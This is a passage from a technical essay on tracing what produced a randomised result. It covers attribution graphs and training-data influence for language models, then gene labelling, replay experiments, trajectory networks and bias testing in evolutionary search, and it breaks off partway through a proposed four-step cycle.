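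Later work has made the graphs faster to produce. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features using their descriptions. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. They then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had a model select interesting ones for people to review. This saves a lot of labour, but a wrong description of a feature can produce a wrong group. *ADAG (2026)*, another system for describing graphs, cites a finding that circuits of ordinary neurons can be about as sparse as circuits of trained features. If so, some analyses may not need a substitute.

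*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a graph more strictly by removing the parts it identifies and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen parts. It also recommends repeating the analysis with several random seeds, because training the substitute involves chance too.

### One graph for every token

An attribution graph explains the scores at one position, so a loan report of 500 tokens needs 500 graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours. At that rate, the report would take 500 to 1,000 hours.

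Even with all 500 graphs, the bank could not explain the whole report, because each graph treats the tokens already drawn as fixed input. Once the model has written "solid", that word is part of the input for every later graph. The graph for the final recommendation may lead mostly to the favourable sentences just before it. Pan, Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem with methods that score input tokens in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. These methods assign much of the credit to the model's intermediate reasoning and little to the original prompt.

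*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs (2025)* uses the term "attribution graph" for a different kind of graph, which connects each token of an answer to the prompt and to all the tokens before it. The weights of a token's incoming connections add up to 1, so each weight is a share of the credit for that token. Multiplying the shares along each path traces the credit back to the prompt. This method improved measures of faithfulness by up to 40 per cent on average.

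In the loan example, suppose such a graph assigns 0.8 of the credit for the approval to "solid", and 0.9 of the credit for "solid" to the 14 months. The 14 months then get 0.72 of the credit for the approval through this path, although they made rejection more likely. The graph cannot show this opposing effect because the shares cannot be negative, and it leaves out the draw because it has no node for the random number 0.82.

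A model's internal activity can affect text many tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a line ending in "habit". But the model took the most likely token at every step. With sampling, an unusual word mid-line could have prevented either ending.

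The bank would do better to find the decisive word by resampling and build a graph only at that position. A graph can include several candidate tokens, so it could show what raises the scores of "short" and "solid" before the model draws a word. That would help explain the 70 per cent, whichever word the model then wrote.

### Word-for-word matches

Even a perfect graph of these scores would not show where the network learned to treat 14 months as short. OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool, searches the public training text of the OLMo models. It finds passages of an output that appear there word for word and cannot be extended without losing the match. If the bank's report contains "has maintained a steady income over the past year", the tool can show which training documents contain the same words.

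A match shows where the words also occur, but it isn't evidence that the document caused the model to write them. If the phrase appears in 4,000 documents, deleting any one of them would probably change nothing. The model might also have formed the phrase from its parts rather than from an exact match. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining (2026)* calls such tracing descriptive evidence and argues that causal claims need comparisons that isolate the change in the data. A comparison that removes a document must also specify what, if anything, replaces it.

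The matches also depend on the draws. A report that continues with "solid" contains different phrases from one that continues with "short", so the tool may return different documents for the same application.

Training documents can influence an output without sharing its wording. Barez and colleagues' survey gives the example of a model translating a story about a dog and a frisbee into Chinese. An influence method attributed the output to English sentences about a singer's career, paired with Chinese translations. These pairs had nothing to do with dogs but could have helped the model learn to translate.

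### Estimating the influence of a document

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it. That takes too much computation for a large model with billions of documents, so influence functions estimate the effect from the model that already exists. Barez and colleagues' survey gives a common modern version:

influence = −∇M · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L measures how the model's error on the document changes with each parameter, and ∇M does the same for the output of interest. G measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain changes to the parameters. The term λI, where I is the identity matrix, keeps the parameters close to their current values.

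Suppose a toy model with one parameter learns the probability of "solid" from ten old loan reports, three with "solid" and seven with "short", so it sets the probability to 0.3. If the error is half the squared difference, then ∇L for a report with "solid" is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. With ∇M and G both equal to 1 and λ equal to 0, the influence is 0.7. Leaving out that report removes a tenth of the total weight, so the estimated drop in the probability is 0.07, from 0.3 to 0.23. Retraining on the other nine reports would give two in nine, or about 0.22.

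The approximation is much harder for a real network. For a network with 7 billion parameters, G would have 49 billion billion entries. A standard shortcut treats each layer separately and splits its part of G into two smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces 281 trillion numbers to 34 million. TracIn avoids G by comparing gradients at saved points during training, but it doesn't account for what happened between those points.

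*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning (2026)* warns that practical influence functions may not estimate the effect of retraining a model without a given document. They can instead estimate how the existing model would respond to a small change in the document's weight if its other predictions stayed nearly the same. That estimate is useful, but it does not justify telling the applicant that the model would have approved her loan if a certain document had been left out of its training data.

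Retraining can test the estimates. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization (2026)* removed the 20, 50 or 100 training samples estimated to be most influential, at most 0.6 per cent of the total, and trained new models. These models had a higher loss on the generated text than models retrained without the samples chosen by a search for shared words. The result supports looking beyond word overlap, but the experiment covered only four passages.

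Comparing methods also takes a lot of computation. The main experiment in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution (2026)*, with models fine-tuned on synthetic documents, used about 2,400 hours of processing on graphics chips. The paper's online demonstration shows which documents each method credits for each token. As with importance scores, the bank should ask about the probability of approval rather than the wording of one sampled report.

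### When the same data produce different models

Retraining has its own random draws, and the experiments with CamemBERT showed that copies trained with different seeds can differ in what they rely on. If the bank trains one model with a document and one without it, the difference may come from the seed. Suppose the probability of approval varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Even with 200 models trained with the document and 200 without it, a test at the usual 95 per cent level would miss an effect of 1 point about half the time.

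In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) account for this variation by studying how a document changes the distribution of outputs over all the models that random training could produce, rather than the output of one model. They report finding training examples that drastically change this distribution without necessarily changing its average.

Suppose that five seeds give these probabilities of approval for the same application:

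| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the document | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Without the document | 28% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 32% | 30% |

A method that measures only the average effect would give the document no influence. But the bank trains one model and uses it for every applicant. If the model is trained on the document, applicants like her could face an approval rate of 10 or 50 per cent, depending on a seed chosen before any of them applied.

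Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give influence functions a firmer basis. The usual derivation assumes that the training problem is convex, which roughly means it has no separate local optima, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. The distributional framework avoids that assumption by deriving influence functions as a limiting case of a method that follows a document's effect through the steps of training.

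Reinforcement learning complicates the question further, because a model may learn from answers it has sampled itself. Removing one example can then change the model's later answers, and therefore its later training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* counts this change as part of the example's effect. A calculation that assumes a fixed set of documents would miss it.

### Access, cost and the claim each tool supports

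| Tool | Needs | Main cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Parameters and a trained substitute | Training the substitute, then interpreting each graph | These internal steps contributed to the probabilities at this position |
| Word-for-word matching | Training text | Indexing and searching the text | These documents contain this passage |
| Influence function | Parameters and training text | Computing gradients for many documents | A small change in this document's weight would shift this probability by about this much |
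| Distributional attribution | Training text and procedure | Estimating variation between training runs, and retraining to check it | This document shifts or spreads the outputs of the models that training could produce |

A bank that rents a commercial model usually has neither the parameters nor the training text, so it cannot use any of these tools itself. With an open-weight model, it could build attribution graphs using the free software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but it would also need a substitute trained for that particular model. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training text, so outsiders can trace outputs to data only for a few fully open models such as OLMo.

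## What can the record of a single search run explain?

The result of a randomised search algorithm is much easier to trace than the output of a language model, because whoever runs the search can save every solution together with the solutions it came from. Suppose a delivery company uses an evolutionary algorithm to plan its vans' routes. The record of the run can show which two plans the algorithm combined to get the final one, and in which generation a mutation moved a stop from one van to another. The company may also want to know whether it got this plan by luck, which is harder to tell from the record.

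### Recording every solution and its parents

Drechsler and colleagues designed a data model, or standard format, for recording runs of both population methods and simulated annealing. It stores each iteration of a run as a list of solutions. Every solution has a number, its content, its quality and links to the solutions it came from. An identity link marks an unchanged copy, recombination links lead to the parents, and a mutation link leads to the version before the random change. Links can also hold details such as the mutation rate. In particle swarm optimisation, a link connects each candidate to the one that found the swarm's best position.

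Anyone can follow the links backwards to find a solution's ancestry. A programmer can also pause the run at any iteration and inspect it, as in ordinary debugging.

Drechsler and colleagues also want to use the links to measure how much chance contributed, because each type of link involves a different amount of randomness. One form of recombination for numerical problems computes a child as u·p1 + (1 − u)·p2, where p1 and p2 are the parents' values and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the parents are 10 and 20, the child falls at a random point between them, whereas a mutation could move it much further. Combining these contributions over a whole ancestry should give a figure for the best solution, such as "a degree of 50% randomness", which Drechsler and colleagues expect to indicate roughly how reliable the result is.

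Drechsler and colleagues built the data model into EvoAl, an open-source optimisation framework, and used it to draw two pictures. One shows the neighbours that a simulated annealing run checked at each step and the one it moved to. The other shows how a particle swarm gradually improved without the pull towards the swarm's best position. The pictures show that the recording works, but Drechsler and colleagues gave no formula for the degree of randomness, did not calculate it for any solution, and did not test whether an algorithm finds low-scoring solutions again more often. They also showed no run of an evolutionary algorithm, where ancestry is most complicated.

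### Labels for single genes

Family trees of solutions quickly become large. Benecke cites an experiment in which the records of 200 runs, each with 1,000 solutions in 300 generations, filled 49 gigabytes. It is also unclear how much credit each ancestor deserves. A child may get nine tenths of its content from one parent and may have nothing left from an ancestor ten generations back. In early work on evolving computer programs, which Benecke also cites, fewer than seven of 500 starting programs had any material left at the end.

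Benecke therefore traces single genes, the individual entries of a solution. His traceable evolutionary algorithm works like an ordinary one but gives each gene a label that identifies the starting solution it came from. In the simpler of two versions, the trace vector, every gene has exactly one label. Recombination moves the labels along with the genes, and a mutation replaces the old label with a new one. The influence of starting solution k is its share of all the genes in the current population:

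I(k) = (number of genes with label k) / (n · s)

Here n is the number of solutions and s is the number of genes in each. The example uses three strings of four bits, and fitness is again the number of ones. In each generation, the algorithm keeps the best string and replaces the other two with two children. The letters show where each gene came from, and M stands for the mutation.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
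|---|---|---|---|
| First string | 0110 (AAAA) | 0110 (AAAA) | 1110 (BAAA) |
| Second string | 1000 (BBBB) | 1110 (BAAA) | 1111 (BAAM) |
| Third string | 0001 (CCCC) | 0000 (ABBB) | 0110 (AAAA) |
| Influence of A | 33% | 67% | 75% |
| Influence of B | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Influence of C | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Influence of mutation | 0% | 0% | 8% |

To make generation 2, the algorithm cuts A and B after the first gene and swaps the ends. This produces 0000 and 1110, the best string so far. C has no children and disappears. To make generation 3, the algorithm recombines 1110 and 0110 after the second gene, which gives the same two strings again. A mutation then flips the last gene of the new 1110, producing 1111.

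Half the genes of 1111 come from A, a quarter from B and a quarter from the mutation. A family tree would show only that A and B were ancestors. But the influence shares need careful reading, because B's share fell by half between generations 2 and 3 even though B supplied the first gene of the two best strings. Most of B's earlier share was in the useless string 0000. C already had a 1 in the last position, which the mutation later supplied. The labels in generation 3 contain no trace of C, so they do not show that choosing different parents could have made the mutation unnecessary.

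Benecke also tried giving more weight to genes in fitter solutions and to genes in positions where the population still varied. Weighting by fitness would lower B's share in generation 2 from 33 to 22 per cent. In the final generations of his first tests, the weighted and unweighted shares did not differ significantly.

The trace vector cannot describe recombination that blends two values, since a blended gene has two origins. Benecke therefore developed the trace list, which gives each gene several labels with weights that add up to 1. The closer a child's value is to a parent's, the larger that parent's weight. If parent A has the value 5, parent B has 15 and the child gets 8, the distances are 3 and 7, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. If a mutation then changes 8 to 10, the mutation's weight is the size of the change divided by the sum of the old value and the change, or 2/(8 + 2) = 0.2.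 The other weights shrink in proportion, to 0.56 for A and 0.24 for B.

The rule for mutations is awkward because the weight depends on the unit of measurement. If the gene is a temperature, a mutation from 20 to 25 degrees Celsius gets a weight of 0.2, but the same change in kelvin, from 293 to 298, gets less than 0.02.

### How operators change the shares

Benecke first tested how different operators affect influence. The task was to minimise the ten-variable Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem. Each run had 20 solutions and lasted 75 generations. He repeated every combination of operators 31 times from each of three starting populations.

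When recombination copied genes and mutation replaced them with new random values, mutation accounted for more than 60 per cent of the final genes from one starting population and more than 85 per cent from another. When recombination blended genes instead, mutation accounted for only 15 to 20 per cent, but the solutions were worse. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the best value in a typical run was 17 to 19 with blending and 5 to 9 with copying. A small share of mutation therefore does not indicate a good result.

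The mutation probability was only 1 per cent, which gives about 150 mutations among the 15,000 genes of a run. Selection could spread these mutations through most of the final population. If a mutation improves a solution, that solution has more descendants, and eventually all 20 solutions may contain the new value. Nine mutations that spread this way, each in a different gene, would be enough to account for 90 per cent of the gene values in the final population.

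Part of the difference between copying and blending comes from how genes are labelled, since a blended gene can have many labels and a copied gene has only one. The labelling also affects how many starting solutions seem to matter. With copying, at most about six of the 20 starting solutions regularly had genes in the final population, compared with about 14 with blending.

Fitter starting solutions tended to have more influence, but there were exceptions. In one population, the second-best starting solution had the most influence under one pair of operators, while the best had no consistent influence. Benecke also examined one run in detail and warned that others could look different, because chance affects which starting solutions survive the first generations. An influence share from a single run may therefore not hold for another.

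### Planting a solution at the start

Benecke tested what makes a starting solution influential by building solutions with chosen properties, adding each one to 39 random solutions and running the algorithm 31 times. This is better evidence of causes than labels alone, because the populations he compared initially differed only in the added solution.

Two planted solutions could have the same fitness but different genes. For example, the sphere function adds up the squares of the variables and is best when they are all 0. The solutions (2, 0) and (√2, √2) both score 4, but only the first has a perfect gene, the 0. With both copying and blending, solutions with more perfect genes usually led to better final results and supplied more of the final genes, as long as they were fit enough to survive the first rounds of selection.

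However, more influence did not always mean a better result. In some tests with blending, planted solutions of poor fitness supplied more of the final genes when some of their own genes were perfect than when none were, but the algorithm's final results were worse.

Starting closer to the optimum made little difference to the final results. Benecke compared planted solutions that had the same fitness and the same number of perfect genes but lay at different distances from the optimum. The results differed significantly in only 23 of 256 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 13 at the 5 per cent level.

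### Problems with several objectives

A delivery company may want its routes to be both cheap and fast. The algorithm must then find a range of good compromises, where improving either goal would worsen the other. Benecke ran NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for such problems, on nine test problems with populations of 10 to 300 solutions. In a typical run with 10 starting solutions, 6 contributed genes to the final population, compared with 113 in a typical run with 300. Starting solutions that were already the best compromises in their population were not consistently more likely to contribute than the rest.

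The tests with NSGA-II used blending, which by itself increases the number of starting solutions that contribute. The higher number of contributors in these tests, compared with about six of 20 in the single-objective tests with copying, therefore does not show that a search with several objectives keeps more of its starting material. The share of mutation also varied with the problem, from about 12 to 60 per cent, with no clear link to the quality of the results.

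Benecke then ran two algorithms on 15 problems, with perfect compromises planted in their starting populations. On problems where most genes have a single best value, the planted solutions usually supplied most of the final genes and greatly improved the results. On the other problems, where the best value of a gene depends on the compromise, the planted solutions had less influence and sometimes made the results worse. On two problems, planted solutions from the ends of the range of compromises drew the population towards them, and NSGA-II then covered the rest of the range less well than it did from a random start.

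### Is a solution "50 per cent random"?

One could measure how random the string 1111 from the example is by scoring each operation in its ancestry and averaging the scores. The ancestry contains one copy, two recombinations and one mutation. If a copy scores 0, a recombination 0.5 and a mutation 1, the string is 50 per cent random. If a recombination scores only 0.1, the string is 30 per cent random, and nothing in the record shows which score is right.

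The score can also change when the solution does not. If the algorithm copies 1111 unchanged for four more generations, four zeros enter the average and the score falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The score also leaves out the random starting population, even though the genes labelled A and B came from random draws too, made before the mutation.

Even with agreed weights, the score would not show whether another run would produce the same result. Mutation is random, but whether its results survive depends largely on fitness. Suppose an algorithm starts from 1110, flips one random bit at a time and keeps the new string only if it is better. Each attempt has a 1 in 4 chance of flipping the last bit, so the algorithm has a 99.7 per cent chance of reaching 1111 within 20 attempts. Almost every run therefore ends with 1111, even though the only change in that string's ancestry is a mutation.

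A low score can be just as misleading. Suppose hill climbing starts at a random point and then always moves to the best neighbour. It makes no random choice after the start, so every recorded step scores zero. If the problem has two peaks and a random start is equally likely to lead to either, another run has only a 50% chance of ending at the same peak.

Ancestry is also weak evidence of what caused a result. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes Avida, a computer environment in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study the evolution of complex features, and reports two mutations that cut fitness by half. When such a mutation appears in the ancestry of a successful program, the list of ancestors doesn't show whether it helped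 make a later improvement possible or was only a setback that later programs overcame.

### Rerunning from saved generations

A stronger test is to return to an earlier point in the run and let chance take a different course:

1. During the original run, save the whole population at regular intervals, along with any settings that change over time, such as the temperature in simulated annealing.
2. Restart the algorithm many times from each saved generation, with a new seed each time.
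3. Count how many of the restarted runs reach the outcome of interest.
4. If the count rises sharply between two saved generations, replay the original run with its old seed to recover the generations in between, and restart from those as well.

Austin Ferguson and Charles Ofria applied this idea to digital organisms in 2023, and *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) applies it to evolutionary search. A potentiating event is one that makes a later outcome more likely. The logic is the same as when regenerating a model's reasoning from a chosen sentence.

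Suppose the delivery company's plan includes an unusual night run between two depots, which saves a lot of money. Of 100 restarts from the first generation, 10 produce a plan with the night run. The number rises to 12 out of 100 from generation 300 and 85 out of 100 from generation 400. The difference between 10 and 12 could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the first 300 generations mattered. Something between generations 300 and 400 made the night run likely.

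The company can use the ancestry record to see what changed in those 100 generations. Suppose a mutation moved one van to another depot. The company can undo that change wherever it occurs in the saved population of generation 400 and restart the algorithm another 100 times. If the night run appears in only 15 restarts instead of 85, the mutation was the main reason it appeared so often.

These counts also answer the question about luck more clearly. From this starting population, the algorithm had about a 10 per cent chance of finding the night run, so the company was lucky. By generation 400, finding it depended little on further luck. The company could not have estimated either chance from the original record, because it contains only one continuation from each generation. To account for luck in the starting population as well, the company would have to draw new starting populations.

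The counts depend on what the company treats as the same outcome. Hardly any restart will reproduce the whole plan if swapping two neighbouring stops counts as a difference. If the company asks only for the same total cost, many restarts may count as matches even though their routes are completely different.

Rerunning also takes a lot of computation. If the original run evaluated 200,000 solutions, restarting it 100 times from each of 50 evenly spaced generations takes about 500 million evaluations, or 2,500 times as many. A first pass with 20 restarts from each of ten generations takes only about 20 million and may be enough to find the stretch where the count rises. Gene labels can further reduce the work within that stretch, because they show which mutations spread through the population and are therefore worth undoing first.

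## What do many runs reveal about a search algorithm?

Restarting one run from its saved generations shows how that run reached its result. The delivery company plans new routes every day, so it also wants to know how its algorithm usually behaves, including whether different runs lead to similar plans, where the runs get stuck and which settings matter. It needs many independent runs, each with its own seed, to find this out.

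### Drawing several runs as one network

*Search Trajectory Networks* (Ochoa, Malan and Blum, 2021) combines the logs of many runs into one graph. At each iteration, the program logs a representative solution, such as the current one in simulated annealing or the best of the population in an evolutionary algorithm. The researchers divide the search space into regions so that every solution belongs to exactly one. Each visited region becomes a node, and each move between regions becomes an arrow labelled with the number of times the runs made it.

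In a small example from the paper, a solution is a string of six bits. A 1 can mean that the delivery company opens a depot at that bit's site. The first two bits alone determine the region.

| Step | Run 1 | Region | Run 2 | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101010 | 10 | 111000 | 11 |
| 2 | 001011 | 00 | 100011 | 10 |
| 3 | 011010 | 01 | 011010 | 01 |
| 4 | 010010 | 01 | | |

If each solution is a node, the network has six nodes and five arrows, and the runs share only the node 011010. If each region is a node instead, the network has four nodes. Run 1 goes 10 → 00 → 01 and then stays in 01, so that node has an arrow to itself. Run 2 goes 11 → 10 → 01. The runs now share two nodes, 10 and 01.

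Ochoa and colleagues define regions by the positions that vary most among the visited solutions. They measure this variation with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p · log2 p, where p is the share of distinct solutions with a given value in that position. Sites 1 and 2 each have a depot in three of the six solutions, so their entropy is 1, the maximum. Site 3 has a depot in four solutions (entropy 0.92) and site 5 in five (0.65). Site 4 never has one, so its entropy is 0 and it cannot distinguish any two of these solutions.

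The network records counts of single moves but not of whole routes. In the example, the arrows lead from 11 to 10 to 00, although neither run took that route. To find out what usually happens after a run has passed through two particular regions, one has to go back to the logs.

### How the choice of regions changes the picture

Suppose the company groups the same solutions by sites 3 and 6 instead of sites 1 and 2. Both runs then start in the same region, separate and later return to it, whereas under the first grouping they started apart. Both pictures are correct, because each shows only where the runs agree about the sites used for grouping.

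The effect is much larger on realistic problems. Ochoa and colleagues ran three algorithms ten times each on a problem with 200 sites and 40 facilities to place. Without grouping, the network had 816 nodes, and no two algorithms shared any of them. Grouping solutions by the 11 most variable sites left 243 nodes, 11 of them shared. One of the algorithms was iterated local search, which repeatedly disturbs a solution and then climbs to a nearby local optimum. Its ten runs found ten different optimal solutions, but nine of these fell into one region. So runs that seemed unrelated had found much the same answer, at least on the 11 sites that varied most.

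The researchers also tried two finer groupings and judged them too fragmented to interpret. Choosing a grouping for readability is sensible, but a readable grouping may not accurately represent how the algorithm behaves. The company should look at several groupings, as the paper does, and rely only on patterns that appear in more than one.

An algorithm can also reach the region containing the optimum without finding the optimum. On the Salomon function, a numerical test problem, iterated local search reached this region in nine of ten runs, and so did differential evolution, a population method that builds new solutions from the differences between existing ones. Iterated local search found the optimum in nine runs, but differential evolution never got close enough to count as a success.

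Ten runs of each algorithm are also too few for a firm ranking. On another function, differential evolution succeeded in eight of its ten runs and iterated local search in four. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur in about 17 of 100 such comparisons. Ochoa and colleagues use the networks to show where the unsuccessful runs ended, which a success rate cannot show, and make no claim about which algorithm is better.

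The method does not depend on the type of search. *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026) applies it to machine learning, where the trajectory consists of a model's predictions after each training step.

### Which settings make the difference?

A network shows what an algorithm does with one set of settings. To find out which settings matter, *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics* (van Stein, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) tested 52,128 versions of two algorithms: 36,288 of differential evolution and 15,840 of CMA-ES, which draws new solutions from a bell-shaped distribution and moves it towards the better ones.

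The researchers ran every version on 24 standard test functions, with 5 and with 30 variables. They ran each version five times on each of five slightly different instances of every function, for about 63 million runs in total. Each run could evaluate up to 10,000 solutions and received a score from 0 to 1, which was higher if the run got close to the optimum early. With 5 variables, for example, a run whose best solution had an error of 0.001 throughout would score 0.5.

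For each function, the researchers trained a model to predict the score from the settings, then used SHAP to divide the predicted score among the settings. For CMA-ES, the predictions matched the measured scores almost perfectly. The researchers intended this close fit because the model only had to summarise these runs, not predict new ones.

One setting in CMA-ES is covariance adaptation, which stretches and turns the cloud to fit directions that have worked well. Turning it off generally lowered the score. Yet it was off in 21 of the 50 best versions (the best for each function and the best overall, for 5 and for 30 variables). In 16 of those 21, turning it on would have lowered the score by at most 0.03. So covariance adaptation usually helps, is often unnecessary once the other settings are right, and rarely does much harm. Someone who saw only these 50 versions might have concluded that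 it was useless.

Conversely, the choice of starting point for new solutions in differential evolution had little effect on average, but changing it in the best overall version for 5 variables reduced performance more than changing most other settings. An average over thousands of versions can hide an effect that depends on a particular combination of settings, which van Stein and colleagues name as a limit of their analysis. The budget is another limit, because with 30 variables, 10,000 evaluations are rarely enough to allow a restart, so the scores may understate the benefit of restarts.

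The researchers measured the effect of chance by treating the seed as one more setting. If an algorithm performs equally well with any seed, the seed's contribution should be near zero. The contribution was small for CMA-ES but fairly large for differential evolution on several functions. But a small average contribution does not make individual runs reliable. On one function with 5 variables, the best version of CMA-ES averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.29 across runs and instances.

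Luck also inflates the winning score when the company chooses the best of many versions. Suppose all 15,840 versions of CMA-ES were equally good and their scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of 25 runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the highest of the 15,840 averages would be about 0.08 too high. The company should therefore rerun the winning version with new seeds before trusting its score.

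### Does the algorithm prefer some places for no reason?

Suppose the company uses a search algorithm to choose the coordinates of a new warehouse, and repeated runs place it near the centre of the map. The centre may be the best place, or the algorithm may drift there on any problem. Researchers call this drift structural bias. *Is there Anisotropy in Structural Bias?* (2021) describes the movement of a search as the combined effect of two forces, the problem and the bias. A bias towards the centre helps the search if the optimum is there and hinders it if the optimum is near the edge.

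Ordinary operators can bias a search towards the centre of the search space. If two parents lie at random points between 0 and 1, each has a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle half. A child placed halfway between them has a 75 per cent chance. Repeated blending pulls the population inwards unless selection counteracts it.

Researchers separate an algorithm's own bias from the influence of the problem by running it on a function that gives every solution a random quality, so no part of the space is better than another. If the algorithm is unbiased, the final solutions of many runs should be spread evenly. If 70 of 100 runs ended in the middle half of the space, that would be strong evidence of bias, because an unbiased algorithm would have 70 or more runs end there only about 4 times in 100,000.

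*Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (2026) describes the BIAS toolbox, which applies 39 statistical tests to the final solutions. At the usual 5 per cent level, an unbiased algorithm would fail about two of the 39 tests by chance, so a single failure is weak evidence of bias. The toolbox passes all the results to a classifier, which predicts whether there is a bias and of what type. In *Deep-BIAS*, van Stein and Caraffini (2023) replaced the tests with a neural network and applied it to 336 optimisation algorithms. They found several types of bias, especially towards the centre and towards a limited set of values.

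In the benchmarking study, the BIAS toolbox also detected a bias towards the centre in 24 of the 25 best versions of CMA-ES for problems with 5 variables. A good score on standard tests is therefore no evidence that an algorithm is unbiased. Before the company attributes the warehouse's position to its customers' addresses, it should run the same algorithm with the same settings on the random function.

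### A proof as an explanation

All these methods describe what happened in a set of runs. For simple algorithms, mathematicians can instead derive the behaviour from the rules. This is called runtime analysis. The standard example is an evolutionary algorithm that maximises the number of ones in a string of n bits. At each step, it makes one copy of its single parent string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy has at least as many ones.

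1. Suppose that k bits are still 0. The child is certainly better if mutation flips exactly one of them and leaves all other bits alone. This has probability k · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)^(n−1).
2. The last factor is never smaller than 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The probability of an improvement is therefore at least k/(e·n).
3. An event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so the algorithm waits at most e·n/k steps on average for an improvement.
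4. The algorithm never accepts a worse string, so it goes through each value of k at most once. Adding the waiting times from k = n down to k = 1 gives at most e·n·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) steps.

The sum in brackets is the n-th harmonic number, H(n). For n = 100 it is 5.19, so the algorithm needs at most about 1,410 steps on average, even if it starts from a string of zeros. If it starts from a string that is half ones, the sum stops at k = 50 and the limit falls to about 1,220 steps.

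The proof shows where the average comes from, whereas a thousand test runs would yield only the average itself. With 100 zeros left, an improvement takes fewer than 3 steps on average. With one zero left, it can take 272, because nearly every mutation misses that zero or flips a bit that was already right. The last bit accounts for almost a fifth of the bound. This is close to the kind of explanation Railton wanted, which derives a probability and leaves out only the random draws.

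The derivation also helps answer "what if" questions. If mutation flips each bit with probability 2/n, the same steps give a bound 36 per cent higher, because the extra flips more often turn ones into zeros. A higher bound does not prove that the algorithm is slower, however. If the algorithm is stuck at a local optimum and must flip three particular bits at once to escape, it will need about 2.7 million steps on average with 100 bits at the original mutation rate.

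The proof works because we know how many single-bit flips improve each possible string. For the delivery company, that number depends on addresses, vehicles and time windows, and nobody can write it down for every plan. One guarantee holds for any problem, but it is useless in practice. Mutation can turn any n-bit string into the best one in a single step with probability at least 1/n^n. The average time is therefore at most n^n steps, which for 100 bits is a 1 followed by 200 zeros.

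Theorists have extended such proofs to populations and recombination, and to NSGA-II on simple test problems. *From Performance to Understanding* (van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025) credits evolutionary computation with a firm theoretical foundation but adds that many nature-inspired algorithms lack a precise mathematical description. Any proof would need one. A proof about a simplified version of a practical algorithm can suggest why progress slows or which mutation rate to try, and the company then has to test the suggestion on its own routes.

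### When a language model writes the mutations

In some newer systems, the mutations come from a language model instead of random bit flips. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, and LLaMEA, a research framework from Leiden University, use the model to change a computer program. They run the new program on test problems and use its score to decide which programs to develop further. In LLaMEA, the programs are themselves search algorithms.

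Scores then vary both because the model samples different programs and because each program makes its own random draws. Suppose 100 new programs from the same request, each run once, have scores with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is a variance of 0.01. If rerunning the same program gives a standard deviation of 0.06, the runs account for 0.06² = 0.0036 of that variance. Differences between the programs account for the remaining 0.0064, which is a standard deviation of 0.08.

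Chance variation between runs can lead a search to replace a better candidate with a worse one and continue from there. Suppose a parent has a true average score of 0.52, its child has one of 0.50, and single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. After one run each, the worse child will outscore its parent 39 per cent of the time. If their average scores over 25 runs each are compared instead, this falls to about 8 per cent.

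*Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (van Stein, Yin and colleagues, July 2025) compared six versions of LLaMEA. Each version used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 100 programs in each of five runs, 3,000 in all. The researchers tested the programs on ten functions with five variables each and recorded every solution the programs tried. They then calculated measures of behaviour, such as the distance between neighbouring solutions, the share of steps that brought an improvement and the longest stretch without one.

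The most successful version kept only the best program so far and asked the model either to refine and simplify it or to write an entirely different one. A version with the same two requests but a population of four, which could lose its best program, did worse. Van Stein and colleagues attribute much of the difference to keeping the best program. That is plausible, but the two versions also differed in population size, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. The "best" program is also only the one with the best measured score, which may have been lucky.

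Programs that scored well tended to try solutions close together, spend little time exploring and improve in about one step out of ten. It is less clear whether these traits caused the high scores. Low exploration, for example, may be a result of success as well as a cause, because a program that finds a good region early will naturally spend the rest of its time there. One could test this by making a good program explore more and measuring its score again.

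The paper also includes trajectory networks, with regions defined by five measures of behaviour. When regions were 0.01 wide on each measure, the runs shared hardly any of them. At a width of 0.1, the runs of five of the six versions joined into one large network. If every measure goes from 0 to 1, there are 10 billion possible regions at the smaller width and 100,000 at the larger, so we would expect runs to share more of the wider regions. The researchers urge caution because they had only five runs per version, one language model and problems with few variables.

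### A proposal for explainable algorithm design

In November 2025, van Stein, Kononova and Bäck argued that systems of this kind rarely reveal why a program they produce works. They propose a cycle of four steps:

1. *Discover.* A language model writes and improves algorithms.
2. *Explain.* Explainable benchmarking attributes their performance to components and settings.
3. *Describe.* Measurements of the test problems, such as how rugged they are, group them into classes.
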